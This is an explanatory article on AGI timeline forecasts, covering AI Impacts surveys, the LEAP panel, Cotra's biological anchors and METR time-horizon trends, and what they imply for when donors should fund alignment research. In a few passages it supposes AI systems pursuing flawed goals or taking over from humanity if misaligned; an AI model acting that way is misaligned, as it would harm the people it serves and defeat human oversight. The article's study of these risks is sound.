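# AGI timeline forecasts and the timing of donations to alignment research

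## What an AGI forecast says and what a donor must decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Since the 2000s, people who think AGI could be dangerous have disagreed about when to fund this research. Some have thought that money spent on safety would be wasted because AGI was too distant or too poorly understood, while others have thought that the research would take so long that it had to begin at once. A foundation or private donor must decide how much to spend this year and how much to keep. That decision depends partly on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which people often misread because forecasters use "AGI" for several different achievements and because a single year is used to represent a wide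 range of possible dates.

### How the threshold moves the date

In September 2026, after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and both help run companies that gain from the claim. Astra scored very well on a puzzle benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, but ARC Prize cautioned that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). A donor can do very little with a claim like Huang's, because nothing could show it to be true or false.

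Forecasters must name a test if their predictions are to be scored, and the tests vary a great deal. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. HLMI could therefore exist while most offices still employed people. It is also a higher bar than AGI, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work, and because the machine has to be cheaper than the worker.

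Other works define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a different survey, used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which machines reach when they can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The HLMI dates in these works therefore refer to three different events.

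Even a small change in a question's wording can matter, and a forecast quoted without the exact wording can be off by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet in each of three surveys, the respondents' combined 50% date for occupations was more than sixty years later than their date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations question followed others about particular jobs, including one that had respondents name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

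Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, takes a different approach and sets practical examinations. Its question about "weakly general AI" once had a grander title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so older articles that cite "the Metaculus AGI date" may mean this one. A single system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

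- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell machine from human, at the standard of the silver award in a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
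- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The site's other question, about the "first general AI system", is harder, and most people would fail some of its tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it. It must answer at least 90% of questions correctly on average across a wide range of expert subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a 1979-era Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. The robot test alone could delay the date by years, because a system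 that could do every lawyer's and programmer's job would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with narrower milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Suppose such a company today replaced all its human coders with the AI system. The system is an automated coder if the company would then move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI help, and if the system would need no more than 5% of the company's computing power. It doesn't need skills outside coding, such as writing a legal brief or folding a shirt, or even choosing good experiments, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste and models separately. The milestone matters because an AI that writes all the code for AI research could make the later milestones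 arrive sooner.

These thresholds have no fixed order. An automated coder might arrive long before a robot can build the model car, and a system might pass all four tests for weakly general AI while being of no use to an employer. For a donor, the best threshold is the one after which the donation can no longer achieve its purpose. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes something close to this in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He looks for the point at which AI causes changes on the scale of a civilisation, for example when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or when it has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because most plans ought to produce results before it, and events are likely to upset any that mature later. He concedes that the boundary is vague, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from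 the valley but whose edge they can't find once they are in the mist.

### Timelines and takeoff

In everyday talk among AI researchers, someone's "timeline" is the date when they expect AGI, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI arrives. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among future years and the possibility that it never arrives. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival.

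Most of these distributions peak fairly soon and then trail off over many decades, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Anyone who hears him say "four years" will probably take it to mean three to five. Ord thinks a sensible official who understood the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. In Ord's view, that summary understates what the forecast tells us but is still better than the single number.

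A timeline forecast covers only the time until a milestone such as AGI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the two and forecasts only the timeline. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from an AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but in other runs progress stalls until developers add more computing power. If takeoff is slow, donors may still have years after it begins to fund useful safety work, while a fast takeoff would make the arrival of AGI something close to a deadline.

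### What the money would buy

Alignment research exists because a capable system can do exactly what its designers specified and still do harm. In 2015 GiveWell described the worry that a system would intensely pursue a flawed goal, which could happen even if the system understood what people wanted. One remedy is to have systems learn values instead of writing their goals by hand. Two of GiveWell's advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic), recommended work on this, including a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that awards points, and the system learns to collect them. The inverse method starts from behaviour and infers the formula. A small project might record people driving, have an algorithm search for a scoring rule under which their driving would earn close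 to the most points, and then test a car that follows the rule on roads nobody had recorded. This is hard because many rules fit the same recordings. Drivers who brake near schools may care about children or about fines, and a car whose rule penalises only fines will speed wherever there is no camera. Paying for the researchers and experiments in such a project is different from funding the development of more powerful AI, even when the builders have safety in mind.

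A donor who wants more alignment research can fund it now. The work starts at once, but the donor has to choose among the projects and people that exist today. The donor can instead invest the money and give later, when there may be more of it and better evidence about what works, but AGI may come first. A third option is to give now to things that make later giving more effective, such as training students, starting organisations or founding a field. Ord's example of founding a field is AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI. When Allan Dafoe described the field to him about ten years before *Broad Timelines*, Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Training people in 2016 would have produced few results by 2018, but it would have given a donor in 2026 far more people to fund. Most donors will combine these options and have to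 decide how much to put into each.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose that forecasters A and B use the same definition of AGI and both give 2045 as their median date. A gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and B gives 25%. That leaves A with a 45% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2045, and B with 25%. Someone who read only the medians in a headline would think the two forecasters agreed.

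A donor with $1 million at the end of 2026 could give it away then or invest it for four years at 5% a year after inflation, which would turn it into about $1.22 million. In this example, research counts only if it is finished before AGI arrives, a dollar buys as much research in 2030 as in 2026, and both forecasters spread their remaining probability evenly over the years up to 2045. The lower rows of the table give the expected amount of research finished in time.

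| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 5% | 25% |
| AGI from 2031 to 2045 | 45% | 25% |
| AGI later or never | 50% | 50% |
| Quick project, give now | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| Quick project, give after four years | $1.15m | $0.91m |
| Four-year project, give now | $0.95m | $0.75m |
| Four-year project, give after four years | $1.01m | $0.83m |

For a project that produces results almost immediately, a donor who believes A gains 15% by waiting, and a donor who believes B loses 9%. The median is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the probability of early AGI.

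In the last two rows, where the project takes four years, waiting comes out ahead under both forecasts, by a slightly wider margin under B. Neither gift produces anything in time if AGI arrives before 2031, so giving now does better only if AGI arrives between the two finishing dates, the end of 2030 and the end of 2034. The probability of that is 12% under A and just under 7% under B. On these assumptions, a high probability of early AGI favours giving now only when the work can be finished early.

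The assumptions favor waiting. Research done in 2027 may make research in 2031 cheaper or better directed, and a little preparation may matter most if AGI arrives unexpectedly early. Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing it today. Any of these considerations could reverse the results in the bottom two rows.

Ord has done a similar calculation for his own work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so he values writing a book at about 80% of what he otherwise would. He once thought there was no time to write another, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

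### Premature or urgent

People call giving premature for two reasons, which they often treat as one. The first is that AGI is far off. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that "long timelines" used to mean there was no sign of AGI within thirty years, if it came this century at all, so any work on controlling it was too early. The second is that nobody can yet identify the useful work, because it depends on what kind of system AGI turns out to be. Even if AGI were five years away, a donor would have nothing worth funding if no project offered any hope of making it safer. And even if AGI were decades away, donors might be able to identify some useful work now, because some problems, such as how to infer what a person values from what the person does, may look much the same whatever system arrives. A change in forecasts therefore can't settle by itself whether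 giving is premature. A donor also has to ask whether past work stayed useful as the technology changed, and Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before his essay.

The argument for giving urgently is that the work takes years and the deadline is unknown. According to Toner, "short timelines" once meant ten to twenty years, and people who held them argued for starting at once because preparation could take about that long. The modern version of the argument puts more weight on uncertainty. GiveWell concluded in 2015 that extreme uncertainty, together with plausible risks and very large stakes, favoured preparing. Ord goes further and argues that waiting for certainty cannot work, because the uncertainty will probably last until there is time only for hurried responses. He compares an official who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who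 hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

The volcano analogy is a good argument against ignoring the early years of a timeline, but a weaker one for any particular donation. A mayor knows what an evacuation plan is and roughly how long it takes to draw one up, whereas a donor to alignment research may not know which work will help or whether money would speed it up. If more money now would only raise the salaries of the same few researchers, or if a later donor could buy the same results in months, the donor could wait whether the deadline was near or distant.

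## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

The two forecasters in the last section differed over the chance of AGI before 2031, and a donor needs an estimate of that chance. AI researchers are an obvious source. Several teams have polled them since 2012, and the dates they forecast have come much closer over that time. But the year newspapers report depends on who replied, how the pollsters combined the answers and how they phrased the question, which alone can move the year by decades.

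### What researchers answered, 2012 to 2024

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They contacted four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at a conference on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) replied. The poll asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, the definition GiveWell later used. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median year for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and the median year for a 90% chance was 2075.

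Attendees of the AGI conference gave 72 of the 170 replies, and people who attend such a conference probably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. Their median year was 2040. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050, but only 29 of them answered.

AI Impacts tried to avoid hand-picked groups by writing to every author it could reach from certain conferences and journals. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it widened the list to six venues. It ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth survey and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had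 invited by mistake.

All four surveys asked when machines would manage every task (HLMI) and when they would manage every occupation.

| AI Impacts survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

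The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the expected wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. The date then moved 13 years earlier between mid-2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, which probably explains the shift.

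The change of sample is another possible explanation, though probably not the main one. AI Impacts went from two venues to six in the same year, but the wider pool gave much the same answers as the old one on the risk of human extinction, so the new respondents don't seem to have been very different. The fourth survey also drew on the same six venues as the third, and the forecast date still moved five years closer in fourteen months.

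### From three answers to one year

The survey's date of 2042 is calculated from all the responses, and no respondent need have given that year. Each respondent gives three probabilities, for instance a 10% chance of HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to these three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves often used for waiting times, which start at zero today, rise, and can trail off over a very long period. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and the analysts choose the curve that minimises the sum of the squared gaps. For each future year, they then average all the respondents' probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by that year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

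Averaging the researchers' probability curves limits how far a few extreme sceptics can push back the combined date. Suppose three researchers think HLMI is as likely as not within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each believes that the chance of its arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 23 years. If the third researcher's answer changes from 100 years to 1,000, the combined date moves to about 28 years, whereas a plain average of the three answers would rise from 43 years to 343.

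It also means the common paraphrase, "half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2042", is wrong. The published year is when the researchers' average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the year by which half of them think HLMI more likely than not. In the example, two of the three researchers think HLMI more likely than not by year 21, when the average probability is still under 50%.

Real surveys can show a similar difference. The tables in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, give median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance that all occupations will be automated, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The combined curve reached 50% only after about 120 years. The median answers are also round numbers, each double the one before, which suggests that many people were expressing a rough sense of "a long time" rather than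 a calculated estimate.

The fitted curves cannot include a chance that HLMI never arrives, because every gamma distribution approaches 100% over time. A respondent who thinks HLMI may be impossible can only show this by giving very late years or very low probabilities, and the fitting procedure turns both into a long delay.

### Years for probabilities, or probabilities for years

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. As its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains, half the respondents are given a set of years and estimate the probability that the milestone will be feasible by each one. The other half are given a set of probabilities and estimate the years. Someone with a settled view should give the same curve either way, but respondents who are given years forecast later dates.

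One plausible reason the two forms of the question get different answers is that asking "by what year will there be a 90% chance?" assumes there is such a year. A respondent who doubts AGI will ever arrive can easily write 2%, 5% and 10% against three given years, but has to invent a date when given the 90%. AI Impacts averages the curves from both halves of the sample. That is reasonable when nobody knows which form better reflects what people believe, but a different weighting would give a different year.

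The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger. It was 69 years in 2023 (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations) and 56 years in the fourth survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts was still unsure of the reason after the fourth survey, although differences in definition and phrasing may contribute.

AI Impacts assigned respondents to question variants at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. Chance can't explain it either, since the gap has appeared in all four surveys. Counting from the year of each survey, the forecasts were 142 years for the occupations and 38 for the tasks in 2022, 93 and 24 in 2023, and 74 and 18 in 2024. Each time, the last occupation was about four times as far off as the last task. News about AI changed both answers but barely changed the ratio, so the cause is probably something in the questions that stayed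 the same.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, so people who fear a war or a collapse would give later dates for occupations. The 2023 figures make it hard to believe that this explains the whole gap. The combined forecast for occupations reached 10% in 2037. The forecast for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was at about 30% in 2037. For the missing instruction alone to explain the difference between 30% and 10%, respondents would have to think there was a two in three chance of a disaster stopping AI research within fourteen years, and hardly any AI researchers plan their careers as if they believed that.

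The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. The occupations question follows questions about particular jobs, so respondents may base their date on the job they think is hardest to automate, while "every task" may make them think of a general level of ability. The steady ratio is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to ask some respondents the occupations question without the job questions before it. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year to measure change, but this also repeats any flaw in them.

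Newspapers nearly always quote the earlier date. AI Impacts remarked in 2022 that its own headline forecast "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that a one-sentence summary of the 2023 survey say that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range represents the researchers' answers more fairly than a single year does.

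### The LEAP panel and its conditional date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, repeatedly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's responses from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

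The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and the baseline is how well people did those jobs in 2025. The definition excludes mainly physical jobs such as plumbing, but it is still demanding. A system that outperformed 90% of lawyers but only 80% of architects would not qualify.

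The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The panelists also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it happens at all. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

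Because the forecast is made "supposing that it happens at all", the 2050 figure excludes the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. The overall probability of AGI by a given year is therefore the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Allowing for the chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
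| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the experts give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, and the person with the median answer to one may not have the median answer to the other. It is still much more accurate than treating 2050 as an ordinary median. The correction is larger for forecasters who think AGI is less likely. A sceptic who gave AGI a 10% chance this century could also give 2050 as a conditional median, which would mean a 5% chance by that year.

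AI Impacts' 2042 and LEAP's 2050 are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap between them does not show that the LEAP panel is eight years more cautious. The 2042 date is also conditional, but on science continuing undisrupted, and its fitted curves assign no probability to "never". AI Impacts' definition includes physical tasks, which LEAP's excludes, while LEAP's requires performance above the 90th percentile.

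The answer to LEAP's question also depends on when panelists agree that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will argue over it for five years, should answer 2045. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a delay is likely. The advantage of this wording is that the Forecasting Research Institute can settle the question by polling its members, whereas nobody has proposed a way to check that machines can do every task.

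### Who replies, and whether they can forecast

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that most people invited don't respond. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Timeline forecasts could be skewed in the same way. If researchers who expect HLMI early were twice as likely to reply as the rest, half the respondents would expect it early even if only a third of those invited did.

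Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies in its *FAQ* that 15% is an ordinary response rate for this kind of survey. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders. It had also tried paying $100, which if anything lowered the response rate. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

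Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to have filled in the survey to raise the alarm, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it is weaker evidence against bias in the dates, because a researcher can be enthusiastic about fast progress, and keen to say so, without having thought about its social effects.

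The evidence on who is missing from the surveys suggests that their dates may be slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the fourth survey too, as Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Their staff see new models before anyone else and may well expect faster progress. In the other direction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Nobody knows the net effect, but only a very strong bias would shift the dates as much as changing "tasks"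 to "occupations" does.

A second complaint is that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting the 2040s. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and have no particular skill at forecasting. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace adds that the answers vary so widely that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined judgment could still be good. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates and as a reason to do more careful analysis.

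LEAP partly checks this by putting the same question to specialists and to superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting record. Both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their conditional medians were three years apart. The experts' date therefore doesn't seem to result from a lack of forecasting skill. Both groups could still be wrong, since they read the same news and may share blind spots. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that both had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous eighteen months, the superforecasters more so.

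### Answers that are old when they appear

AI Impacts published its fourth survey 21 months after collecting the answers. The forecast date for HLMI had moved by five years in the 14 months before the answers were collected, so a reader in September 2026 had good reason to doubt that researchers still held the same views. AI Impacts had released its 2023 results more than a year before a journal printed them because, Grace argues, peer review is slow and survey results are worth more when they are fresh, but it did not release the fourth survey as quickly.

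Even LEAP's forecasts became dated quickly. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some well-known forecasters have since changed their forecasts again. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2030 in the last section, now expects an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several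 such statements. It notes that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's report, and that most people even in this small and worried circle still think the extreme risks are a few years away. Because a journalist picked these few people for being alarmed, their statements show that some informed people changed their minds after the surveys closed, but not that AI researchers in general did.

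The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition is far less demanding than LEAP's or AI Impacts', and an online poll of 103 people is weak evidence. More than half of the researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with 65% of them expecting it within five years or believing it already existed.

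### How much the experts disagree

Surveys are better at measuring how much experts disagree than at predicting when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that LEAP asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, though all had access to much the same evidence. A donor can therefore infer very little about other experts' views from one expert's confident forecast, whether high or low.

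Researchers disagree just as much about what would follow HLMI. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% thought it likely. These answers are ten years old, but they show how far researchers were from agreeing on takeoff speed, and therefore on how long after HLMI a donation could still be useful.

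For a donor, the early part of the forecast matters more than the median, and the wording of the question shifted it by fewer years. In 2023, the two questions' 50% dates were 69 years apart, but their 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart. That difference still matters, since a donor would treat a 10% chance within four years differently from a 10% chance within fourteen. Under both wordings, though, the forecast chance of full automation within the working life of a student whom a donor might fund in 2023 was too large to ignore, which the 2116 median alone does not show.

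The LEAP panel also forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question closer to Toby Ord's threshold of change on the scale of a civilisation. The panel used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% for an effect at least as great as that of agriculture. The superforecasters' figures add up to about 32%. The experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree it exists by 2039.

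The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and the 20% comes from medians. They also don't contradict each other, because a system could transform the economy or help start a war while it was still worse than the best architects. A donor who waits for experts to agree that AGI has arrived, or who plans around the date when they expect to agree, could find that the changes the money was meant to prepare for have already happened.

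## Forecasts built from compute models and measured trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They pick a quantity they can measure, such as the computing power used to train an AI system, estimate how much of it AGI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that amount. Readers can check each step of such a forecast and change the ones that look wrong, which they can't do with a survey answer. But the forecaster still has to guess the amount AGI would need, and a small error in a growth rate compounds every year.

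### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when someone could first train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander explained her four-step method on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Biological Anchors*. His later post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares it with subsequent events.

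1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Project how much computation developers will be able to use each year. This depends on the price of computing, on how much they are willing to spend, and on algorithmic progress, which lets them get the same result from less computation.
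4. Find the year when the available computation reaches the amount needed.

Nobody knew the answer to step 2, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found each one. For some, she started from the human brain and varied the length of the tasks a network would have to practise, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Her median forecast was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

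The anchors are strange, but they affected the forecast less than the growth rates did. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and Alexander describes the increase the model required as about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude). Cotra expected effective computation (available computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes nearly 22 years, and an anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than two years.

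Effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to an assessment by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten describes. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes under 12 years. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Her large mistake was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. On these figures, that underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in the growth rate.

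Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an improvement of some 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving results on a simple test, but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

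In 2022, Cotra revised her median to about 2040, largely because she decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, since it could soon develop the remaining capabilities, and that a system might learn this work without practising very long tasks. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She now put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%, the figure she had previously given for 2036.

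A donor who relied on the 2020 report would have been misled most about the early years. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributed this partly to Cotra's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, where a range would have reflected how little anyone knew. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

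### How METR measures a time horizon

Computing power is an input, and a forecaster who uses it has to guess what ability it will buy. METR measures ability directly. Its staff collect tasks, most of them in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then have an AI model attempt the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can take this form:

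P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, P is the model's chance of completing it, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. If H is 12 hours and k is 1, the model completes a third of 24-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks. These hours measure a person's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

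Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of several models. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one about every four and a half months.

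The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

### From twelve hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. That is 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.8 doublings. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Other forecasters use a doubling time of about four months. At 89 days per doubling, 3.8 doublings take 338 days, so a model released in January 2027 would have a one-month horizon.

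That model would still fail half the time at month-long tasks, so an employer would not call it dependable. The last column of the table therefore shows the same calculation for 80% success. It starts from the early Mythos model's time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, which is 5.7 doublings short of a month.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, 50% success | Month-long tasks, 80% success |
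|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | June 2029 |

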